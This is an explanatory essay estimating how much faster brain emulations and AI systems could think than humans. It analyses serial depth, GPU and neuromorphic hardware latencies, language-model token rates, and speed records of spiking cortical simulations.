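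Travel time is also only part of the delay in a computer. Switches have to read each message and send it down the right link, messages queue when too many need the same link, and the receiving processor has to fetch the strength of the synapse from memory. If this adds one microsecond to each spike's journey, the ceiling for the 100-metre hall would fall from 30,000× to 10,000×, and the ceiling for the 10-centimetre device would fall from 30 million× to about 15,000×. Shrinking the machine a thousandfold would then raise the ceiling by only 50%, because nearly all of the remaining delay would come from handling the messages.

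## Whether faster components make faster thinking

A processor can complete millions of clock cycles between two of a neuron's spikes, and an electronic signal can cross a brain-sized device millions of times faster than a spike crosses a brain. A mind built from such parts would think millions of times faster than a brain only if it needed no more sequential steps than the brain does and the machine finished one of those steps per cycle.

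### Serial depth

Suppose a computer has to add up 1,024 numbers. A single adder has to do 1,023 additions in a row. With 512 adders, the computer can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one number is left, which takes ten rounds. Both methods carry out 1,023 additions, but adding in pairs takes about a hundredth of the time. More adders would not make it faster, because each round depends on the results of the round before. Adding in pairs has a serial depth of ten, so it takes at least ten times as long as one addition.

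Thoughts have a minimum duration for the same reason. The number of neurons or transistors matters only when there are too few of them to do at once everything that could happen at once. Beyond that point, the limit on the speed-up factor is

*T* / (*k* × *t*),

where *T* is the time the brain takes for one step, *t* is the time the machine takes for one of its own steps, and *k* is the number of machine steps, one after another, that it takes to reproduce one brain step. Bostrom's ratio of ten million is what the formula gives for a 5-millisecond brain step, a 2 GHz clock and a *k* of 1. Most of the disagreement about the speed of digital thought is about *k*, or about what should count as a machine step.

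### The hundred-step argument

Bostrom estimates that the brain can perform only about a hundred sequential operations per second. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard had made the same argument in the early 1980s. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the small number of sequential steps the most obvious limit that biology places on theories of the mind.

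*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) argues that the brain must do a huge amount of work in parallel because its neurons are slow. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so only about a hundred such responses can follow one another in that time. The best AI programs of the day needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) uses the same reasoning to reject the idea that the brain runs a stored program like a conventional computer, since neurons would be many orders of magnitude too slow.

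Some tasks leave time for even fewer steps. *A high-capacity model for one shot association learning in the brain* cites an experiment by Kirchner and Thorpe in which people had to tell pictures of animals from other pictures and began making the correct eye movements after 120 milliseconds. Each brain region along the path therefore has only 10 to 20 milliseconds to process the signal and pass it on, enough time for one or a very few spikes per neuron.

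However, recognition is one of the quickest things the brain does. If a neural step takes 5 milliseconds, ten minutes of hard thinking could contain 120,000 steps in a row. The argument limits only the number of steps per second, to about 200. A machine that reproduced each step in 5 microseconds would run at 1,000 times human speed, whether it was glancing at a picture or working through a long proof.

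Each neural step is also complex. Beniaguev's network needed seven layers to imitate a single neuron, and at that rate a hundred neural steps become 700 layers in series. An emulation that advances 0.1 milliseconds at a time takes 5,000 steps to cover half a second of brain time, fifty times Feldman's count. If programmers knew which hundred steps mattered, they could probably write a program with far fewer steps in series, but the main attraction of emulation is that it wouldn't require anyone to understand the brain that well.

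Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronic switches were already a million times faster than neurons, but didn't conclude that computers would soon outpace brains, because they thought wiring was a more serious problem. A neuron connects to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip rarely fed more than six. Modern machines get round this by sending many messages over shared links, which causes the switching and queueing delays.

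### The 10,000× estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares allow a thousand operations per spike, so their *k* is 1,000. If a transistor switches a billion times a second and a neuron fires a hundred times a second, the transistor switches ten million times between two spikes. Dividing by 1,000 gives their speed-up of 10,000×.

They explain the allowance with a deliberately crude model of the brain, in which every neuron is either firing or not, and hard-wired circuits determine which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors. They accept that it probably couldn't do what a brain does, because real spikes rise and fade at different speeds and fixed wiring cannot learn. The 1,000 operations allow for some of the missing detail. A spike's strength could change 999 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before, and the estimated speedup would still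 be 10,000×.

Yudkowsky and Soares use existing transistors to show how fast human-style thinking could be in principle. They say they are not predicting how many operations it would take to simulate a neuron down to its transmitters, let alone its proteins. Their 1,000 operations also cover only the effect of a spike. They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, although they would be surprised if that needed much more than a thousand switches in series.

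That is probably right. By Lennie's figures, the average neuron in human cortex makes 17,500 synapses, so it also receives roughly that many. A circuit that added 17,500 inputs in pairs would finish in 15 rounds, and if each addition took 20 switches in series, the total would be 300 switches in series. Even a thousand extra switches would lower the estimate only to 5,000×.

The spike rate matters more. At a hundred spikes a second, the machine has 10 milliseconds for each one. If spikes must be accurate to the millisecond, the machine has to complete its 1,000 switches ten times as often, and the estimate drops to 1,000×.

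The estimate also assumes that each switch can follow the last immediately, with every input already available. A circuit designed for a particular brain might come close to this, but general-purpose chips do not.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) that no useful computation takes just one clock cycle. His example is the A100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) for AI work with a clock rate of up to 1.41 GHz. Reading a number from the L1 cache, the closest memory, takes about 30 cycles, and reading one from the L2 cache, the next closest, takes 200 to 350. Setting up each job on the chip adds more delay.

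Matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network, consists of multiplying and adding many numbers at once. An A100 chip needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and at least 100 microseconds for one that makes good use of the whole chip.

These delays make a large difference when set against a neural step of 5 milliseconds.

| Operation on an A100 | Time | Number that fit in 5 milliseconds, one after another |
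|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 7 million |
| Read from L1 cache | 21 nanoseconds | 235,000 |
| Read from L2 cache | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 20,000 to 35,000 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 1,100 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 microseconds | 50 |

On such chips, an emulation that needed one small multiplication per neural step could run up to 1,100 times as fast as a human brain. If it needed seven in series, as Beniaguev's network might, the limit would be about 160×, and with large, efficient multiplications it would be about 7×.

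Erdil applies the same reasoning to language models. A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. To produce each token, the chip must pass the text through all of the model's layers in order, and it cannot start the next token until it finishes the current one. Erdil assumes a typical model has about 100 layers, with at least two matrix multiplications in series per layer. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can write 50 tokens a second. The chip can process many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, but this does not speed up any individual answer.

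Much of the apparent conflict with Yudkowsky and Soares comes from what each side means by existing hardware. Their 1,000 switches take a microsecond, less than a quarter of the time an A100 needs for its smallest multiplication. So the 10,000× estimate may be reasonable for existing transistors wired in a new way, but it is too high for the AI chip Erdil describes.

Erdil also makes the stronger claim that today's models do not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He cites an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100, the A100's successor. A language model uses 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so the brain has enough computing power to produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second.

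This part of the argument is much weaker because it compares throughput, and no person can use the brain's spare throughput to finish a sentence in a hundredth of a second. Commenters also objected that the figure for the brain is a guess at what happens inside it, whereas a chip's operations per second measure results that a user can get.

### Replies to the objection

One commenter under Erdil's post replied that the same criticism applies to neurons, because the interval between two spikes, which the commenter put at 10 milliseconds to a second, isn't the time a useful piece of thinking takes either. This is a fair point and a good reason to compare whole tasks instead of components. But the criticism applies much more strongly to the chip. The brain can recognise a picture in about a hundred neural steps, while the 20 milliseconds that Erdil allows for one token is 28 million clock cycles.

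Another reply is that faster steps allow longer algorithms. If a machine's basic step is a million times shorter than a neuron's, a program could use a million times as many steps in series as the brain and still keep pace with a person. Engineers therefore don't need an algorithm with as few serial steps as the brain's. This is a reason to expect that machines can match human thought, but not much of a reason to expect a large speed-up, since each additional step reduces the speed advantage.

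A third argument, from a commenter, compares power density. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 for the brain. Chip designers usually use extra power to raise the clock rate. The commenter infers that once someone works out how to run the brain's computations in silicon, it will be fairly easy to run them many orders of magnitude faster.

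The hundred-thousand-fold difference in power density suggests that the brain's slowness is not a physical limit on thinking, but it is a poor estimate of the difference in speed. Power density includes power that does no useful work, and a chip may well use more energy than the brain for the same computation. The difference would also be much smaller if the chip's volume included its cooling equipment.

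An engineer who works on AI chips proposed building a machine with a separate multiplier for every connection in a model, to avoid reusing multipliers. By the engineer's calculation, an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion connections has to use each one about 310,000 times per token. The proposed machine would need 310,000 times as much silicon. The engineer treated the brain as a machine with a clock rate of 1 to 2 kilohertz, and thought the proposed machine could run one to two million times faster.

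Erdil answered that such a machine might be too big to be that fast. For a network with 10¹⁵ connections, the silicon would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes about 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock signal shared by the whole machine could tick only about 300,000 times a second, which is 300 times the brain's kilohertz. The engineer pointed out that designers would spread the multipliers over thousands of chips with separate clocks and give each layer of the network its own cluster. The clock rate could then stay high, but Erdil noted that signals passing between clusters would delay each token in much the same way.

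Placing successive layers next to each other, or stacking the chips, would shorten those delays. Nobody in the discussion worked out by how much, so the claimed million-fold speed-up is still a calculation about multipliers that omits most of the communication.

### How fast language models run

Language models show how fast large neural networks run in practice, although they are not emulations. Erdil's 50 tokens a second turned out to be far below the limit. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* discusses a 2025 demonstration in which specialised chips from Cerebras ran Llama-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, at 1,500 tokens a second. The system completed its task in about 1.5 seconds, a twentyfold improvement.

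At that rate, each token takes 0.67 milliseconds. If the model produced tokens one at a time and needed 200 multiplications for each, a multiplication took about 3.3 microseconds, which is less than the A100's minimum of 4.5. An A100 working at that minimum would produce about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil's figure of 50 therefore describes a chip that a company is trying to use efficiently, and is a poor guide to how fast a language model can run when speed is the priority.

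Generating tokens faster also costs more per token, because small multiplications finish sooner but leave most of the chip idle. A provider can use more of the chip by processing many requests together, which spreads the cost over more users but makes each one wait longer for each token. Specialised chips ease this trade-off, partly by keeping a model's parameters closer to the circuits that use them.

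Speed also trades against quality. A model with fewer layers writes faster because it has a lower serial depth, but its answers are usually worse. GPT-3.5 took less time per token than GPT-4, but Erdil thinks it is fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on difficult tasks. Tokens per second are a particularly bad guide to thinking speed for models that reason at length before they answer. If a model first writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning, the user waits ten minutes for the answer at 50 tokens per second and 20 seconds at 1,500.

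*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists several further ways to speed up a model. Engineers could merge layers, train models to reason more tersely, use larger vocabularies so that each token holds more, or build a model's parameters directly into a chip. By the essay's guess, all the improvements together might cut the 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds. Nobody has tried that combination, and some of the changes would probably reduce quality.

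Several of these ideas work by reducing serial depth, which is easier for a language model than for an emulation. A company can merge two layers of a language model if the answers remain good enough. Designers of an emulation have less freedom to skip steps, because the emulation would have to do more than give good answers.

A language model in 2025 could write a page far faster than any person, but it still reacted too slowly to interrupt someone naturally. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay, puts a large model's delay before its first token at about 500 milliseconds and a voice assistant's delay before replying at 500 to 1,000. People in conversation respond to each other five to ten times a second, and they decide where to look or move their hands about ten times a second.

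A machine can also be slower than people over a whole task, even when its parts are much faster. In 1997, Deep Blue was about as strong as the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Erdil thinks chess programs on ordinary computers could have matched the best players only with orders of magnitude more time per move. Another commenter doubted that even the extra time would have been enough, because human players also improve with more time and were better at choosing which lines to examine. A home computer's transistors were already millions of times faster than neurons, but it lost because it searched less cleverly.

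### How fast people think

Comparing machines with people also requires a figure for human speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, which is that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to choose one of 1,024.

Zheng and Meister give the example of an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters a word, that is ten keystrokes a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. They found similar rates for other activities, including speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

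The measure counts only information that matters to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted by Scientific American, describes the limit as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

The senses take in far more information than behaviour expresses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* explains that Zheng and Meister multiply about 6 million cone cells in one eye by 270 bits a second each to get 1.6 billion bits a second. They describe the hundred-million-fold gap between input and behaviour as largely unexplained. Part of the gap depends on where one measures the input. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the million or so cells that carry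 signals out of the eye together send only about 10 million bits a second, which still leaves a millionfold gap.

The output figure also depends on how it is measured. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites a study of 17 languages in which speech carried about 39 bits a second. Speakers of faster languages put less information into each syllable, so the rate was nearly the same in all of them. That study measured the information in the sounds. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) gives an estimate based on words instead, 13 bits a second, which is close to Zheng and Meister's figure.

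The main criticism, from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, is that the limit doesn't hold for the unconscious control of movement, though they accept that it seems to hold for deliberate thought. Walking, for example, requires continuous adjustments that people make without deciding to. In their view, movement control engages most neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. The figure of 10 bits a second therefore best describes the pace of deliberate, goal-directed behaviour.

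Even for deliberate thought, the figure is a poor guide to how much computing an emulation would need, because the emulation would have to reproduce all the brain activity behind each keystroke, including activity that never affects the text. It also doesn't limit the speed-up, since an emulation running at 1,000× would produce 10,000 bits a second. The figure could matter more for AI systems that do not copy the brain, because they might reach the same decisions with far less internal work.

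Erdil estimates that a language model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, ten times the typist's two. By the same conversion, the Cerebras system wrote 600 words a second, as many as a typist emulated at 300× would. Most adults read about four words a second, so these speeds are half as large a multiple of reading speed. A commenter on Erdil's post estimated that language models work at 10 to 100 times human speed on tasks that both can do. That range fits these figures for ordinary chips, but it was already too low for the fastest specialised chips in 2025.

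These figures all measure how fast text is produced, which is only a rough measure of how fast someone thinks. A typist can copy text without composing any of it, and someone working on a hard problem may write one useful sentence in an hour. A language model may write thousands of words to reach an answer that an expert would see at once. Comparisons of thinking speed are most meaningful when both sides complete the same task to the same standard.

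METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted measure of AI progress called the "time horizon", which is easy to mistake for a comparison of how fast models and people work. It is the estimated length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, but the model itself might need ten minutes or two days. If a company doubled a model's speed without making it more capable, its time horizon would stay the same.

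## How fast brain simulations run and what limits them

Brain simulations are better evidence about emulation than language models are, because they do part of what an emulation would have to do. As of October 2026, the fastest digital simulation of realistically connected cortex runs at 22.7 times biological speed. It has about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain. A 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain took about two minutes to simulate each second of brain activity.

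Both results are far below 1,000×, let alone Bostrom's 1,000,000×, mainly because a computer has to do so much coordination between time steps.

### One simulation cycle

Large simulations divide the neurons among many processor cores. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes four operations that the cores repeat every cycle.

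1. Update: each core moves its own neurons forward, adding the input that has arrived and noting which neurons fire.
2. Collect: the cores gather the identity numbers of the neurons that fired into short lists.
3. Exchange: the cores send these lists to the cores that hold the receiving synapses.
4. Deliver: each receiving core looks up the synapses of every neuron on its list and adds their strengths to the future input of the target neurons, in a time slot that depends on each synapse's delay.

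A core can't start the next cycle until it has received every spike that might affect its neurons, since it can't correct for a late one. So all the cores wait for the slowest one, and then for the exchange of spikes to finish.

The shortest delay in the network determines how often the cores have to exchange spikes. If every spike took at least 1 millisecond to arrive, the cores could work through ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds before exchanging spikes. In the benchmark that most groups use, the shortest delay is 0.1 milliseconds, so the cores have to do this after every step.

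Each 0.1-millisecond step requires little arithmetic. The benchmark's 77,169 neurons fire at an average of 3.2 Hz, so only about 25 of them fire in each step. Each has about 3,880 outgoing synapses, which makes roughly 96,000 synaptic events. A modern chip could do 96,000 additions almost instantly if the numbers were next to each other in memory, but a spike's targets are scattered across the network, so the cores of ordinary computers spend most of their time waiting for data. *NeuroRing* (2026), which describes another simulator, identifies the large number of targets per neuron as the benchmark's main difficulty.

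### The standard benchmark

The benchmark is a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of brain surface, based on measurements from rats and cats. It has about 300 million synapses and four layers, each with excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, which are simple models that add up inputs whose effects fade over time.

*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) explains why this model became the standard. Earlier models of local cortex had fewer neurons and synapses than the real tissue, and nobody could be sure how the downscaling affected their activity. The 2014 model included every neuron and synapse below its patch of surface, which made it more realistic but much harder to run. At first, simulating one second of activity took several minutes.

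| Year | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 servers with ordinary processors | 0.4× |
| 2018 | One GPU | 0.5× |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, a machine with thousands of small processors | 1× |
| 2021 | One GPU | 1.4× |
| 2022 | Two servers with ordinary processors | 1.9× |
| 2022 | 345 programmable chips in an IBM machine | 4× |
| 2023 | One GPU | 3.7× |
| 2023 | 35 programmable chips (neuroAIx) | 20× |
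| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7× |

The figures up to 2023 come from Senk and colleagues' review, and the last is Schöfmann and colleagues' own result. Both papers report the "real-time factor", the reciprocal of the speed-up factor, so a real-time factor of 0.05 means a 20× speed-up.

SpiNNaker's designers were aiming for real time, so its result reflects that goal more than the machine's limits. They had also planned for 1-millisecond steps. With the benchmark's shorter steps, the machine ran at a twentieth of real time in 2018. It reached real time a year later, after engineers changed how the cores shared the work.

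For ordinary processors and GPUs, most of the improvement came from smaller transistors. Halving a transistor's length and width fits four times as many into the same area, and simulators sped up by about as much as the number of transistors that fit. The 2018 GPU used a 12-nanometre manufacturing process and the 2023 GPU a 5-nanometre process, which should have made simulations 5.8 times faster, and they became 6.8 times faster.

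neuroAIx broke this pattern. Its programmable chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, used a 28-nanometre process, yet they ran the benchmark more than five times as fast as the best GPU of the same year. Their advantage was a dedicated router that sent spikes quickly between chips. Senk and colleagues point out that programs on ordinary processors needed more time just to communicate between servers than neuroAIx's speed allowed for everything. For this kind of simulation, then, a good way of moving spikes was worth more than several generations of smaller transistors. The disadvantage is that changing the neuron model on such chips often means redesigning the circuit.

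The speed record for brain simulations has risen by little more than 10% since 2023. Neuroscientists would like to reach 100× real time, mainly to study learning, which can take days or weeks in a brain. At 22.7×, simulating a day of brain activity takes about an hour.

These speeds may overstate how fast an emulation would run. To pass the benchmark, a simulation has to reproduce the statistics of the network's activity, such as average firing rates and the correlations between neurons' firing. Senk and colleagues report that these correlations stay the same if the program replaces all the synaptic strengths in a group with their average. The program can also generate the random connections as it runs, which saves a great deal of memory. An emulation couldn't use either shortcut, because the differences between one person's synapses and another's are a large part of what it has to copy.

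Schöfmann and colleagues stored every synapse separately, so their result is a fairer guide. But their simulation couldn't learn, because its synapses never changed.

### Why eight chips were slower than four

Graphcore designed its chips for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own small memory beside it that it can read in six clock cycles. Four chips have 5,888 cores, so each core simulates about 13 of the benchmark's neurons.

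At 22.7×, the machine took 4.4 microseconds to simulate each 0.1-millisecond step. When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the hardware to eight chips, each core had half as many neurons and synapses to handle, but the step took at least 6.4 microseconds and the speed fell to 15.6× at best. If calculation had been the bottleneck, the step would have taken about 2.2 microseconds.

The simulation ran fastest on four chips, the fewest that could hold the network in memory. Splitting the network over more chips saved little time, because updating the neurons was already the smallest part of the work. It also slowed the exchange of spikes, which had to travel between more chips, and more cores had to wait for each other.

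Uneven work adds to the waiting. Each core runs six threads, or streams of instructions, in turn. Schöfmann and colleagues estimate that a thread processes 2.7 synapses in an average step, but that the busiest thread in the machine processes about 18. All the others wait for it to finish. Dividing the network more finely lowers the average but tends to increase the busiest thread's load relative to the rest.

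Most of each step is overhead. Graphcore's chip runs at 1.85 GHz, so a 4.4-microsecond step lasts about 8,150 clock cycles. In that time, a typical core updates 13 neurons and delivers 16 synaptic events, which would take fewer than 1,500 cycles even at 50 cycles each. The core spends the rest searching lists, combining results, exchanging spikes and waiting. Coordinating the network makes each step nearly four orders of magnitude longer than the theoretical limit of one cycle.

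### A whole fruit fly brain

Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, simulated a network based on the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that link the same two neurons, leaving 15 million connections, and ran the network on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Loihi 2 is a neuromorphic chip, meaning its circuits are specialised for neurons and spikes.

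The fly's wiring was harder to fit onto the chips than random connections. Most neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has more than 10,000, and a core's memory is small. Wang and colleagues' first method needed 20 chips and a limit on the number of inputs per neuron. Their second method compressed the connections to fit them all onto 12 chips. They still had to cap the strength of about 1,100 unusually strong connections, which changed some neurons' firing rates.

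With time steps of 1 millisecond, the chips ran 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary computers. Brian 2 took 4 to 14 seconds to simulate each second, so the chips' speeds relative to a living fly are much lower than these multiples.

| Average firing rate | 0.1 ms steps | 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 Hz (sugar experiment) | 19× | 81× |
| 0.5 Hz | 5.3× | 10× |
| 1 Hz | 3.6× | 5.6× |
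| 5 Hz | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 10 Hz | 0.6× | 0.7× |
| 40 Hz | 0.2× | 0.2× |

The highest speeds come from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar in a simulated fly brain. Only 0.3% of the brain's neurons fired. A living fly's brain is presumably more active. When every simulated neuron fired once a second, the speed dropped from 19× to 3.6×.

The two columns also show that the number of steps limits the chips' speed when the network is quiet, while the number of spikes limits it when the network is busy. Longer steps mean ten times fewer rounds of updating and waiting. This made the simulation more than four times faster in the quiet sugar experiment, but it made almost no difference at 40 Hz because the chips had just as many spikes to deliver. If human cortical neurons average well under one spike a second, as the energy budgets suggest,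 their low activity would help an emulation considerably.

In the sugar experiment, the Loihi chips took 5.4 microseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step. neuroAIx took 5 microseconds and the Graphcore chips took 4.4. The similarity between such different machines may be partly a coincidence, since the networks and firing rates were different. Still, all three were small machines running simple neurons on hardware well suited to the job. At about 5 microseconds per step, they ran at about 20 times real time, a fiftieth of the speed needed to reach 1,000×.

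### Simulations the size of a human brain

A 2024 simulation by Lu and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues to show that simulations at this scale are possible, had 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain. It ran on 14,000 GPUs, roughly 120 times slower than real time. Its neurons were heavily simplified, so it was a test of scale and did not come close to reproducing a person's brain.

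Compared with the Graphcore simulation, it had about a million times as many neurons and ran about 2,700 times more slowly. The two used different programs, chips and models, so comparing them doesn't reliably show how speed falls with size. But even with simple neurons and a very large computer, the larger simulation ran slower than real time.

Schöfmann and colleagues' method can't yet run a human-sized network, because the memory next to each core is too small. Each of their four chips held about 75 million synapses. Simulating a brain with 180 to 320 trillion synapses at that density would take 2.4 to 4.3 million chips. Even the next larger benchmarks, which have at least ten times as many neurons, would be hard to fit.

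### Analogue chips

An analogue neuromorphic chip avoids time steps altogether. It contains an electrical circuit whose voltage rises and falls according to the same equation as a neuron's, so the chip doesn't need to calculate the voltage. The sizes of the circuit's components determine how quickly the voltage changes. A circuit that took 20 microseconds to do what a neuron's membrane does in 20 milliseconds would run at 1,000×.

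BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, works on this principle and runs small networks far above real time. This is good evidence that electronic neurons can be very fast, but much weaker evidence that a simulated brain could be, because the chips have so few connections. Each BrainScaleS-2 chip has 131,072 synapses, 256 for each neuron circuit. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the cortical benchmark would need more than 2,000 chips.

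By Lennie's estimate of 17,500 synapses per neuron, one human cortical neuron would use the synapses of nearly 70 circuits. A brain with 180 trillion synapses would need about 1.4 billion chips. Some digital neuromorphic chips have similar limits. IBM's TrueNorth allowed only 256 inputs per neuron, which Wang and colleagues call unrealistic.

Late spikes would also be a problem in large analogue networks. When a message is late in a digital simulation, the other cores wait and the simulation slows down. An analogue circuit can't wait, because its voltage keeps changing even if the spike hasn't arrived. At 1,000× brain speed, a spike that takes 1 millisecond to travel between two neurons in the brain would have 1 microsecond to travel between two circuits. That is plenty of time on a single chip, but the deadline would be difficult to meet across many thousands of chips.

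### The hardware a human emulation would need

Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain vary widely because it is unclear how much biological detail an emulation must include. The estimates in a 2008 report by Sandberg and Bostrom, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second, a difference of a factor of a million billion.

Zanichelli and colleagues work out the requirements of two models. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which need 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the ion channels in each with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how a spike forms. Its synapses also become temporarily weaker or stronger with use. A single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment can need more than a thousand operations per millisecond.

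The complex model is still a simplification, and some researchers think hundreds of compartments per neuron might be necessary. Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie memory, so an emulation built on either could not form new memories.

On these assumptions, Zanichelli and colleagues find that one modern GPU could simulate a fly's brain, a small group of GPUs a mouse's, and one of the largest AI clusters a human's. However, these estimates count only operations, and the researchers warn that real simulations may run much more slowly. For mammalian brains, they consider memory capacity and the connections between chips the main bottlenecks, ahead of processing power.

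The problem has been getting worse because peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over a decade, that comes to about 240 times the processing power, but only 10 times the memory speed and 5 times the connection speed. Forecasts of emulation speed based only on the growth in processing power are therefore likely to be too high.

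### An estimate of 5×

According to a rough estimate published online in 2026, a human emulation using the more complex model could run at up to about 5× on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Its author used an AI model extensively for the calculations, but the estimate is worth going through because it combines most of the limits described above and its steps are easy to check.

The first step in this estimate is to calculate how many GPUs the emulation needs, assuming a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. If the program updated every synapse 10,000 times a second, at 16 bytes each, it would have to read 27 million terabytes of data per second. An H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second, so the emulation would need 9 million of them.

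Most of those updates are unnecessary. Between spikes, a synapse's state fades along a known curve, so the program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate the faded value. It still has to keep all the synapses in memory. The estimated requirement is 1 to 3.5 million gigabytes, depending partly on how many weak synapses the program can leave out. At 80 gigabytes per GPU, that is 10,000 to 40,000 GPUs, with a central estimate of 20,000.

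Each of those GPUs holds 4.3 million neurons. The program can skip idle synapses, but it has to update every neuron at each time step because voltages keep changing between spikes. A five-compartment neuron takes about 345 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, so each GPU has to do about 1.5 billion operations per step. At 130 trillion operations per second, each step takes about 11 microseconds to compute.

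To run at *N*×, the emulation has to finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds.

| Speed-up factor | Time for each step | Time left after updating the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | None |

At 5×, only 9 microseconds are left for delivering spikes and exchanging them between 20,000 GPUs. At 10×, there isn't enough time even to update the neurons. At 100×, the whole step would have to finish in the time a single message takes to cross the network and return.

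The 5× figure may well be too high for this hardware, because the estimate leaves out the time each GPU would take to fetch the synapses that receive spikes. If neurons fire once a second on average, each GPU has to update roughly half a million synapses per step, assuming the program leaves out the weakest ones. At 64 bytes each, that is 32 megabytes, which an H100 could read and write in about 11 microseconds at its top speed. But GPUs usually reach only 10% to 30% of their top speed when the data are scattered, so fetching would take 36 to 107 microseconds. Even if the GPUs updated neurons while fetching synapses, the emulation would run at only 1× to 3×.

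If neurons fired at the lower rate of 0.16 spikes per second, Lennie's average for the cortex, fetching would take 6 to 17 microseconds, and a speedup of about 5× would look plausible again. However, most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex.

The estimate also uses the minimum number of GPUs that can hold the synapses, which is a choice about cost rather than a physical limit. With ten times as many GPUs, updating the neurons would take about 1 microsecond, and fetching the synapses would take 4 to 11 microseconds at one spike per second. If exchanging spikes took another 4 microseconds, the emulation would run at about 6× to 11×. Adding even more GPUs would help little, because the exchange would take up a growing share of each step. So general-purpose GPUs might do somewhat better than 5×, but 100× looks out of reach for this kind of program.

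### Which limits engineers could relax

A simpler neuron model would remove most of the arithmetic. Leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need roughly 90 to 900 times fewer operations than five-compartment neurons, so the 11 microseconds would shrink to about a tenth of a microsecond or less. The overall speedup would be much smaller, because the GPUs would still have to fetch synapses and exchange spikes. The 86-billion-neuron simulation already used simplified neurons and ran far slower than real time. A simpler model might also leave out something essential, given how much of a cortical neuron's behaviour depends on its dendrites.

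Putting memory beside the processor looks more promising, because it speeds up both fetching and updating. Each Graphcore core simulates only 13 neurons. Updating them would take about 4,500 operations if each had five compartments, or 2.4 microseconds at one operation per clock cycle. Adding this to the present 4.4 microseconds would give a speed of about 15×. Detailed neurons would therefore slow simulations much less on such chips than they do on GPUs, although their synapses would need more memory.

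But no one has shown that this approach works at anything near the scale of a human brain. That would take millions of chips, and the benchmark ran slower on eight chips than on four. A larger network would gain more from extra chips than the benchmark did, because it would have more work to divide among them. But it is unclear whether millions of chips could exchange spikes within a few microseconds, especially since signals take longer to travel between chips that are farther apart.

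Purpose-built chips could speed up the exchange of signals. neuroAIx's router is the best example so far, and its chips were made with an old process, so a newer version might be considerably faster. Engineers could also build circuits that update a detailed neuron in far fewer cycles than a general-purpose core. But the fastest results from specialised digital hardware come from machines with 35 chips or fewer, running simple neurons with fixed synapses. These results make it plausible that a small piece of cortex could one day run at 100× or more, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast a whole brain could run.

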